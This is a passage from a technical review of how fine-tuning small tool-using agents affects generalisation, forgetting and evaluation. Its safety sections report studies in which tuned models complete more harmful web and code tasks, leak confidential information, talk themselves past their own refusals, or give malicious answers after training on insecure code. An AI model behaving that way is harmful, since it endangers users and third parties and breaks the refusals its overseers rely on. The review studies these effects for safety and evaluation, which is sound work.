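| Worked reasoning | 100 | 58 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 67 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts nearly solved the problem of renamed moves but did not help with harder puzzles or with card values above those in training. Worked reasoning helped with both. A developer who expects renamed tools and harder tasks would therefore want both varied prompts and worked reasoning.

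The table also shows supervised fine-tuning beating reinforcement learning, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Sokoban, the model was rewarded for matching the search program's next move, not for solving the puzzle, so it was still learning to imitate. The Llama model reached only 43% on familiar puzzles after this training, which suggests a poor training run. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model trained with reinforcement learning on each game, so the best supervised results also depended on reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the best average over the test variants, which inflates the scores in every row.

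Lin, Wen and colleagues had already applied the same idea to small tool-calling models in *Hammer* by training them with random names, a method they call function masking. A name memorised from one example is useless in the next, so the model can lower its loss only by using the descriptions. This would explain why their models handled random names in the test better than xLAM-1B did. Rewording the tools in the training data also removed most of the drop on the forbidden-tool test in the Beijing environment.

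Masking takes little extra work because a program can apply it to existing traces without running the agent again. The program also has to replace the old names wherever they appear in the written reasoning, or the reasoning will refer to tools that are not in the list.

Training data also need requests that no listed tool can serve, like those added in *Hammer*. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes harder examples for a 4B model. Each one replaces all the tools that came with a request with one to three others on a similar topic, so the model can't reject them just because they look unrelated. The 1,500 examples made this way replace as many ordinary ones, which keeps the dataset the same size and makes the effect of the change easier to measure.

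### The source and number of examples

A comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can also be unfair because one method gets more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the two methods often share the same questions, but reinforcement learning uses several attempts at each one while supervised fine-tuning sees a single solution. In their own experiments, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per question.

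Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per question did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

One set of about 15,000 solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and another came from the 7B model itself after reinforcement learning. The 7B model's own solutions led to better results on the other tasks, and a mixture with 30% from the larger model was better still.

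Hou and colleagues then increased the number of examples:

- With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, supervised fine-tuning came close to it on the other tasks.
- With the incorrect attempts added as well, about 138,000 in all, it did about equally well.
- With 138,000 examples, of which 10% came from the larger model, it did better.

The benefit from incorrect attempts is surprising, because training on mistaken actions clearly hurt performance in *AgentRefine*. Hou and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. This is less likely to hold for agents, because a wrong tool call can change a booking or a file, and every later step then starts from the wrong state.

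To explain why more examples helped, the researchers had a language model label the method used in each solution. It found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often, and successfully, on the other tasks.

They also proved a version of this for a very simple model with one attention layer. Each question has K correct answers, each reached from a different clue, and the test shows only one clue at a time. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, so the model learns them all. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reliably learns any answer that makes up at least 1/log K of the training examples, but it succeeds at most half the time on answers that make up 1/K or less. The proof fits the experiments, though a real model is far more complicated.

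The best data for supervised fine-tuning came mostly from a model that had already had reinforcement learning, which limits the practical lesson that supervised fine-tuning can beat reinforcement learning. When Hou and colleagues repeated the largest experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, training on the best mixture gave a score of 42.6, effectively tied with reinforcement learning at 42.5. Training on data from the larger model alone gave 39.7, which is the relevant figure for a developer who has only a large model's outputs to learn from.

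The averages also hide large differences between tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, the 7B model scored 9.2% untuned and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. After training on one Qwen3-14B solution per question, it scored 1.1%, far below chance. As in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may come from more reliable answer formatting.

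For agents, too, the strongest model is not always the best one to imitate. Raoof and colleagues recorded five large models on the same mix of tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set of traces. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student, which scored 3.75% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The student trained on traces from GLM-4.7, an older and less capable model, scored 8.61%. The experiment doesn't show why, but GLM's traces may have been easier for the small model to learn from.

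### Learning from the model's own attempts

Training on a model's own outputs may also protect the abilities it already has. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average loss on other tasks. For supervised training, they used correct answers from a 70B Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task, then the loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

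| Model and trained task | Imitating the 70B model | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
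| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Imitation sometimes taught the new task better, but it always lowered scores on other tasks more. The models went through the imitation data only twice, and scores can fall early in training and recover later, so some of this drop might have been temporary. A lower learning rate made the drop smaller, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

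Chen and colleagues explain the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and each counts in proportion to its probability under p. Let π be the model in training and π\* the ideal model for the new task. Then, apart from terms that training can't change:

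- supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(π\* ‖ π), which is large when π gives a low probability to answers that the ideal model would give;
- reinforcement learning, in its usual form with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), which is large when π gives answers that the ideal model would not.

Under the first measure, the model has to make every recorded answer probable, including wording it would never have used. This makes other outputs less probable, which may include behaviour that other tasks need. Under the second, the model can raise the probability of good answers it already sometimes gives and leave the rest unchanged.

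The form of the ideal model in reinforcement learning points the same way. If π₀ is the starting model, r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the penalty, then

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Every correct answer becomes more probable by the same factor, so correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, and the model keeps its own style. Training a model to imitate another doesn't guarantee that these relative probabilities stay the same.

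This account goes against the common expectation that the second measure should cause more forgetting because it lets a model abandon old behaviour altogether. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that this does happen if the model has a single peak that must move from the old task to the new one. If it starts with two peaks, reinforcement learning moves one and leaves the other almost intact, while supervised learning takes probability away from the old peak. They argue that a language model is more like the two-peak case because it has many abilities.

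The penalty for drifting is not the main reason the models forgot little, since they usually forgot just as little without it. A simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm learned less but also forgot little. The robust methods all trained the model on its own current attempts.

Training on the model's own answers mostly prevented forgetting when the researchers collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Forgetting remained severe when they collected correct answers once, from the untuned model, and trained on that fixed set. Collecting new answers for each pass takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, but the model must still attempt the tasks repeatedly. An agent therefore needs a test copy of the booking system or database, where failed attempts do no harm.

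It takes fewer resources to keep using the large model's outputs but select among them. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describes methods that collect several responses to each question and keep the one to which the small model already assigns the highest probability.

### Rewriting the reasoning in the student's style

Traces pair each action with reasoning, which a developer can replace while keeping the action. In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this for web agents and made two other changes to the data. They started from 52,000 recorded steps in AgentTrek, a collection of web traces, and tested the agents on other benchmarks without further training.

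Their method first selects a subset J of the steps in each trace, with the aim of maximising

Σ Φ(j) + λ Σ D(i, j)

Φ(j) measures how closely the web page at step j matches the user's goal. D(i, j) measures how much steps i and j differ in the page or in the reasoning and action, whichever difference is larger. Without D, the method could choose ten nearly identical views of the same page. The weight λ is 1. A program picks the best pair of steps and then repeatedly adds the step that increases the total most.

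The method also shortens each page to the elements around the one the recorded agent used. It adds another stage for Qwen3-8B, which normally reasons before it acts. Before fine-tuning, the model receives the goal, the history, the page and the recorded action, and writes its own reasoning for that action. It then trains on this reasoning and the recorded action.

These are the success rates in per cent on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks:

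| Training data | Gemma3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.7 | 5.5 | 16.4 |
| All 52,000 steps | 9.1 | 10.9 | 17.7 |
| 10,000 random steps, shortened pages | 8.5 | 9.1 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 selected steps, full method | 11.5 | 14.5 | 21.2 |

Training on a carefully chosen fifth of the data worked better than training on all of it and took roughly a tenth of the time. For Qwen3-8B, selecting steps without new reasoning gave 17.0%, new reasoning on random steps gave 18.2%, and combining the two gave 21.2%. These differences are only a few points on one benchmark, but the combined method also matched or beat every alternative on the other four tests.

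Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues report that training a reasoning model on reasoning written by another model can push its score below that of the untuned model. A plausible explanation is that when the style is unfamiliar, much of the loss comes from the wording rather than the choice of action. Training then largely changes how the model reasons, and may disrupt the reasoning it needs on unfamiliar websites.

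But their results don't isolate this effect. In the experiment that varies only the reasoning and the selection, no version of Qwen3-8B fell below the untuned model's 16.4%. The large drops occurred when the model trained on all 52,000 steps with shortened pages. Its success rate fell from 35.2% to 15.5% on basic office-software tasks and from 61.1% to 40.3% on simple browser tasks. With the same borrowed reasoning but full pages, it scored 33.3% and 59.4% on the two sets of tasks.

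The shortened pages are therefore a more likely cause of the largest drops in score. They always keep the correct element near the middle, so a model could learn to look there. That shortcut doesn't help in deployment, where nobody knows the correct element in advance. Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't normally write such reasoning, also fell below its untuned score on several benchmarks after training on shortened pages from a second collection. But it improved after training on shortened pages from AgentTrek, so shortening can't be the whole explanation either.

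Reasoning written to justify a known action has another weakness: it may not be reasoning that would have led the model to that action.

### More tasks or more traces

A developer who can afford more data can record more runs of the same tasks or find new tasks. Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments on such choices. In the smaller experiments, they tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 traces and changed one factor at a time.

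The source of the tasks had the largest effect. The best of 95 sources raised the score on the software repair tasks to 32.3%. The worst, the operating-system part of the AgentTuning data, left the model unable to solve any of those repair tasks.

Keeping the total at 10,000 traces, they then compared a single source with mixtures of the best ones:

| Training tasks | Software repair | Smaller terminal test | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
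| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best source only | 30.7 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| Best 4 sources | 29.3 | 17.0 | 8.2 |
| Best 8 sources | 28.0 | 15.9 | 8.6 |

This separates the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. The single source was software repair tasks, and the model trained on it did slightly better at repair but about half as well on Terminal-Bench. A developer who tested only software repair would have chosen the narrowest data.

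The team then scaled the data up to 100,000 traces, but recording more runs of the same tasks stopped helping at about 32,000. One of its four sources had supplied only 997 distinct questions, so the team used a language model to turn them into more than 21,000 versions, some of them harder or with added constraints. A 32B model trained on data that included these versions kept improving between 32,000 and 100,000 traces, gaining 7.7 points on software repair and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The new recipe also included more runs of the harder tasks, so the new versions may not account for all of the improvement.

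Similar rewriting had made no reliable difference at 10,000 traces. It probably helps only when the alternative is repeating the same task descriptions many times.

More data sources did not always help. Going from 4 to 16 sources lowered the 32B model's software repair score from 45.3% to 40.3%, presumably because the additional sources were weaker. Longer traces helped in the 8B experiments, where keeping only traces with at least five turns worked better than removing runs that had timed out. The gain remained when the team equalised the total amount of text.

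The team set aside five benchmarks, covering code editing, function calling, medical records, general assistance and finance, until it had finished designing the data. An 8B model trained on 100,000 traces improved on all five, raising its average score from 11.2% to 28.4%. Another 8B model, trained on 18,000 traces from a different project, was almost as good at software repair but scored 3.7% on code editing, below the untuned model's 11.7%. The untuned model scored so low on some tests that part of the first model's improvement probably came from learning to operate the agent software at all.

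### Choosing tools the model has never seen

None of those experiments focuses on unfamiliar tools. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to find the right tools when an agent has thousands, too many to describe in one prompt.

The model first splits a request into steps, such as booking a flight and finding a hotel. A search program returns up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model chooses one from their descriptions. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on examples from Llama-4-Maverick, a 402B model. Reinforcement learning followed, with one reward for plans whose steps led the search program to the right tools and another for choosing the right tool.

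The training data had about 20,000 requests and 1,419 tools. Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on four other collections. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Each cell gives the success rates for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, and the last column shows Maverick's best result with several prompting methods:

| Test collection | Untuned | Supervised | Supervised, then reinforcement | Maverick |
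| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolBench G2 | 0.9 / 4.4 / 11.2 | 21.8 / 23.0 / 23.9 | 23.7 / 23.5 / 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla | 5.5 / 8.7 / 8.0 | 17.6 / 14.5 / 26.8 | 21.2 / 19.7 / 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT | 44.8 / 49.7 / 53.4 | 64.7 / 65.9 / 66.4 | 67.9 / 68.2 / 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench | 5.8 / 45.6 / 55.3 | 54.4 / 59.2 / 66.0 | 63.1 / 72.8 / 72.8 | 80.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped in all twelve cases, and reinforcement learning improved the results slightly further each time. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to limit a small model to the tools it was trained on. One likely reason is that the list of candidate tools changed from example to example, so the model had to read the descriptions to choose well. The untuned models are a rather weak baseline because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which often ran too long to produce an answer.

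The test collections differ in how unfamiliar their tools were. About 91% of the tools in ToolBench G2 were new, but they came from the same online marketplace as the training tools. Gorilla and CRAFT have different kinds of tools, such as machine-learning models and functions for mathematics, but each request needs only one tool, so the researchers skipped the planning stage. TaskBench requires both planning and new tools, but it has only 103 requests and collections of 23 to 40 tools. It is the only test on which Maverick beat the trained models, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that planning needs some knowledge of the domain.

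The models also never called the tools they chose, so the study can't show whether they would fill in the parameters correctly, notice an error or recover from one.

### Which changes have evidence on small agents

Varying tool names has the most direct support, because *Hammer* and the Beijing environment both tested small models on altered tools, although *Hammer* concerns choosing and filling in function calls more than completing whole tasks. Step selection is supported by results on complete web tasks with 4B to 8B models, and mixing task sources is supported by results on complete coding and terminal tasks at 8B. Rewritten reasoning has been tried on a single 8B web agent. The evidence that rewording tasks at large scale helps comes from a 32B model.

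The evidence for several other changes comes from tasks outside tool use. Experiments on the games Sokoban and General Points support combining worked reasoning with varied prompts, and experiments on mathematics training support matching the amount of data that reinforcement learning uses. The experiments on collecting new answers for each pass used instruction-following and general-knowledge tasks.

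The last of these is worth trying first on small agents, despite the resources it takes. An agent that practises on its own attempts also encounters its own mistakes and the tool replies that follow them, which recordings of a large model never contain. But if every practice run uses the same tools under the same names, the agent can still memorise those tools and names.

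## Loss of general abilities and safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on traces changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the recorded actions. If a change makes the correct booking call more likely but refusals of harmful requests less likely, the loss penalises the drop in refusals only if the traces contain such refusals. A test made up only of booking tasks would not detect that drop either, so a model can pass every test of its new task after losing other abilities.

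A specialist model behind a fixed interface does not need much general knowledge, but it still has to follow new instructions, and its task may require other general skills. For example, one of the models in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* estimates the nutrients in a meal, so it needs its other languages when users describe meals in them. The agent also has to refuse harmful requests, because users can still type anything into a fixed interface and the agent can act on it.

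### Better reasoning, worse instruction following

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, in two ways. One model imitated correct worked solutions by a 32B model. The other learned by reinforcement learning on the same problems. These are some of the scores in per cent:

| Test | Untuned | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
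| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Spotting invented information (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

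The supervised model improved in mathematics, science and planning but got worse on the other five tests. The reinforcement-learning model improved on all eight. Some of the supervised model's losses are probably failures to give a usable answer. HaluEval questions normally call for a yes or no, so guessing would score far above the supervised model's 2.3%. These failures still matter for an agent, because other software has to read its output.

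Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For the last four tests in the table, the index is −41 for the supervised model and +29 for the reinforcement-learning model. The raw scores are more useful to a developer, because the index can mislead. Another supervised model, trained on solutions written without long reasoning, has an index of −250 even though it averaged higher on those four tests than the first supervised model (29.0% against 21.1%). It had learned much less mathematics, so the index divides its losses by a small number.

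The researchers also calculated the index for more than 20 published models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning transferred better. They attribute this to supervised training moving the models' output probabilities further from their starting point than reinforcement learning did. Their measure of drift in the models' internal states fits this explanation less well. On the non-reasoning tests, it was nearly the same for the supervised model in the table (38.2) and the reinforcement-learning model (36.9), though their scores differed greatly.

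Ren and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions from a 32B model, think Huan's training was too short. Their own model also became worse at following instructions after a single pass through the data, but longer training reversed the loss. When they trained on the same problems for the same number of updates, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning on all five mathematics and reasoning tests, with mixed results for general abilities. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a model's general abilities, but a developer who stops early may well end up with a weakened model like Huan's.

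### General abilities after training on agent traces

The study with the most reassuring results for agents is *NINJA*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026). Its agents read a bug report and find the code that needs to change. A "navigator" searches for promising files and sends "inspectors" to examine them. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B on 462 navigator traces and 275 inspector traces from Claude Haiku 4.5, then used reinforcement learning. They tested general reasoning before and after, and the table gives the average over six tests in per cent:

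| Model and role | Before | After traces | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B navigator | 85.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| 14B inspector | 85.3 | 85.5 | 84.6 |
| 30B navigator | 58.0 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| 30B inspector | 58.0 | 60.2 | 60.0 |

The largest fall on any single test was from 75.0% to 71.7% in a mathematics contest, or one problem in 30. The 30B model improved, perhaps because it learned from the traces to reason before acting.

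However, all six tests cover mathematics, science or related subjects, and none measures instruction following or refusals. Four of them appear in Huan's study, where the supervised model improved on all four while its instruction following fell sharply. The *NINJA* tests could therefore have missed a similar loss. The supervised stage was also short, with only two passes through a few hundred traces.

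Two studies of other agent traces tested a wider range of abilities. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on several collections of agent traces. Most collections improved reasoning scores, including in school mathematics, but all of them lowered scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and on a test of common sense. *From Final Artifacts to Trajectories* (2026) reports no systematic loss on four tests, including one of instruction following, after training on long research traces. Its training data also contained a modest amount of general instruction data, which may have prevented the loss.

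The scoring method can also hide damage. *InstructReplay* (2026) taught new facts to three 4B models from different families. Their scores collapsed on tests that required them to write an answer, but barely changed on MMLU. The researchers had scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the listed options, so the models never had to write anything. This kind of score is a poor check on an agent, which has to write every tool call. Having the untuned model answer about 10,000 general instructions and mixing those answers into the training data largely prevented the damage, and worked better than using answers from existing datasets.

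Instruction following seems especially fragile. After medical fine-tuning in *MeditronFO* (2026), it fell by 31.4 points in Apertus-8B, 17.6 points in EuroLLM-9B and 20.5 points in the larger Apertus-70B. Some of the tuned models gained on MMLU-Pro, but mostly because more of their answers were in a readable format.

### Harmless traces and harmful requests

The most direct evidence on safety in small agents comes from *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, by Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmless traces, making one version for web browsing and one for writing and running code. They then gave the web agents 63 harmful tasks on simulated websites, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse, and the code agents about 2,000 requests to run dangerous code, such as deleting system files. The web columns are numbers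 of tasks, calculated from the published percentages:

| Model | Web: completed | Web: refused | Web: neither | Code: carried out | Code: refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 | 28 → 19 | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 | 44 → 26 | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 | 52 → 19 | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |

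All three models completed more harmful tasks after tuning, but not always because they refused less often. On web tasks, the Qwen model refused more often after tuning but still completed four times as many harmful tasks, because it had previously failed at most of them. The GLM model's results were similar. Only the Llama model clearly refused less often on web tasks, but all three did on code tasks.

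The web agents' instructions included "try your best not to reject user's demand", which may explain why two of the models rarely refused even before tuning. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the tuned Llama web agent, which in another table completes 76.2% of the harmful tasks and refuses none, though both sets of figures show a large change.

The Llama code agent's success rate on harmless household tasks, which it performs by writing code, is 71.77% both before and after tuning. If both scores are right, greater skill is unlikely to explain why it ran more dangerous code after tuning, which would suggest greater willingness instead. But two scores that match to the second decimal may be a copying error.

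Large models can have the same problem. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on sets of about 1,000 tool-use traces and placed each resulting model in a scenario where it could leak confidential information. The untuned model leaked it in 4.6% of runs. The rate rose to 7.3% after training on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, to 11.0% with harmless traces written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to 15.5% with harmless traces written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training did not affect the MMLU score. The choice of model used to write the traces seems to matter, though Dixit used a single prompt for the scenario and the result could depend on its wording.

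When Dixit asked Gemini for traces that included harmful actions, such as slowing down another user's program, the rate reached 24.9%. Deleting the harmful actions from those traces lowered it only to 24.6%. A developer who removes bad steps from traces may therefore keep more of the bad behaviour than expected.

### Why refusals weaken

A model that stops refusing harmful requests might have lost the ability to tell them from harmless ones, or it might still have that ability but not act on it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested these two explanations on 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on harmless data.

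For each original model, a probe (a simple classifier) was trained to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activity, then applied unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every tuned version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last piece of input before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, and to 87% in the others. The information about whether a request was harmful was still present, but it had less influence on how the answer began.

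Hahm and colleagues found something similar in their agents. Before tuning, the Llama web agent began every refusal with "I cannot". Tuning made words that start an action much more probable at the beginning of a reply. When the researchers forced each reply to begin with "I can't", the tuned agent refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

They then had a language model propose 100 gentler openings and chose the one that best balanced refusals and success on ordinary tasks. This raised the refusal rate by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 points on code tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by only 1.8 points. The remedy needs no retraining, but it is incomplete, since the Llama code agent still refused only 35.6% of the dangerous requests.

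In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on general instruction data, in which users make varied requests and the replies fulfil them, weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases across the seven main models. Training on mathematics problems or medical questions mostly did not. Results from Hahm and colleagues suggest that agent traces are not as safe as this other narrow data. This may be because, in agent traces as in general instruction data, nearly every request is an order and nearly every reply starts to carry it out. Cao and colleagues did not train on agent traces, so this explanation is untested.

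Training on long written reasoning can weaken refusals further. Ren and colleagues trained their 8B, 14B and 20B models on the same mathematics solutions with and without the long reasoning. Attempts to get harmful answers from the models succeeded substantially more often after training with the reasoning, and the increase was much smaller without it.

The untuned models often gave a short refusal. The models trained on long reasoning began with a warning, then found a reason to answer, such as the request being "for educational purposes". This pattern appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models learned to keep looking for a way around any obstacle and applied this to their own refusals.

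Their experiment shows that the reasoning text contributes to the harm, but not which part of the text is responsible. Training with reasoning also makes answers far longer, which gives the model more room to drift away from a refusal. The damage can also occur without reasoning, as it did with Dixit's traces, which contained none. A developer who adds worked reasoning to help an agent adapt to new tasks should retest its refusals afterwards.

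Reinforcement learning may harm safety behaviour less than imitation does, but the evidence is indirect. *Retaining by Doing*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that imitation caused larger average losses on tasks other than the one being trained, and these tasks included two safety tests. The averages don't show how much of the difference came from safety.

### Narrow training on harmful data

Training on deliberately harmful data can do much broader damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They then asked it about everyday photographs unrelated to race. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 1.4 before training to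 70.7 after it. On questions without images, the average after training was only 41.2. Although the title refers to agents, the tests involved no tools or multi-step tasks.

Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training data was harmful. They give the same score and margin of error for a smaller adapter trained only on harmful data, so one of the results may be a mistake.

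In the best-known example of narrow training changing unrelated behaviour, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). The tuned model gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example by recommending a hitman to someone unhappy with her husband, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, which is reassuring for developers with clean traces. The malicious behaviour was also nearly absent in weaker models.

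This failure differs from the loss of refusals, because the models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. A test of refusals alone would miss it. A test in ordinary conversation might miss it too, since Betley and colleagues got malicious answers more often when they asked for replies in the form of code. It makes sense to test an agent's safety in the format it uses at work.

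Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early helps prevent broader misbehaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before the misbehaviour appears. Betley and colleagues also saw the two develop at different times, but performance on the narrow task kept improving after the misbehaviour began, so they doubt that stopping early would be enough.

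### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Many developers of small agents train an adapter instead of the whole model. The usual method, LoRA, leaves each of the model's large tables of weights, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000. The original weights don't change, so a developer can switch the adapter off and use the untuned model for other requests. But while the adapter is on, it affects every input, including those unrelated to the traces.

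A 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces that result at the learning rate that is best for learning, but finds that full fine-tuning also forgets less when the learning rate is lower. In its experiments with GPT-2, a small older model, some version of full fine-tuning always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* found that the two methods forgot about equally when LoRA's adapters covered all the main parts of the model.

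For refusals, the evidence favours adapters. Cao and colleagues trained two 8B models both ways on the same three sets of instruction data, for 200 steps each. The table gives the range of compliance with harmful requests, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Adapter, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 40.6–70.8 |

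The two methods used different learning rates, so part of the gap may be due to how much each model had changed by step 200. The adapters still did serious damage.

A model trained with a smaller adapter can also look safer than it is if the test questions have no images. With a rank-8 adapter, Gulati and Raval's model scored 1.2 for harmfulness on questions without images, about the same as the original model, but 39.1 on questions with images.

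## How held-out end-to-end tests are built and scored

An end-to-end test gives the agent a complete task, lets it call the tools and checks the result. It can detect overfitting only if its tasks differ meaningfully from the training traces, so a developer has to decide what to hold out before deciding how to score the results.

### Why a random split is weak

Setting aside a random tenth of the recorded traces is the easiest way to get test tasks. This works when the examples are unrelated, but agent traces tend to come in groups. Suppose a log contains 300 runs of one refund procedure that differ only in names, dates and amounts. A random split puts about 270 in the training set and 30 in the test set, and a model that has memorised the procedure will probably pass all 30. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test reached the model during training.

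Liang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist*, measured how much the split between training and test sets can matter. They tuned three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters to plan drug-discovery work with 18 tools, such as one that generates molecules and one that ranks them. They listed valid sequences of tools, then had GPT-5.5 write several differently worded requests for each. If the resulting 1,263 examples are split at random, requests for the same sequence end up in both sets.

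When the researchers split the data by request, the tuned models gave exactly the right tool sequence for 91.5% to 97.9% of 47 test requests. When they split it so that no sequence appeared in both the training and test data, the models scored between 45.2% and 54.8%. The models had learned something about combining tools, but the easier split made them look almost perfect at it. Their true ability may be a little higher than the second set of scores, because a different order of tools can sometimes do the same job.

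Developers can remove many near-copies automatically. *FocusMem* (2026), a study of memory for agents that operate graphical interfaces, discards a training trace if it has the same task identifier, annotated example, or instruction (with specific values blanked out) as a test task. With the values blanked out, "cancel order 4417 for Ms Lee" and "cancel order 2093 for Mr Okafor" count as the same task.

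Leakage can also happen outside the training data. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a 7B data-analysis agent with a hand-written list of synonyms. Five phrases on the list appeared nowhere in the development or validation questions but matched all 16 ambiguous questions in the test. The researchers removed the phrases before running the test and added an automatic check for any others.

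### Levels of separation

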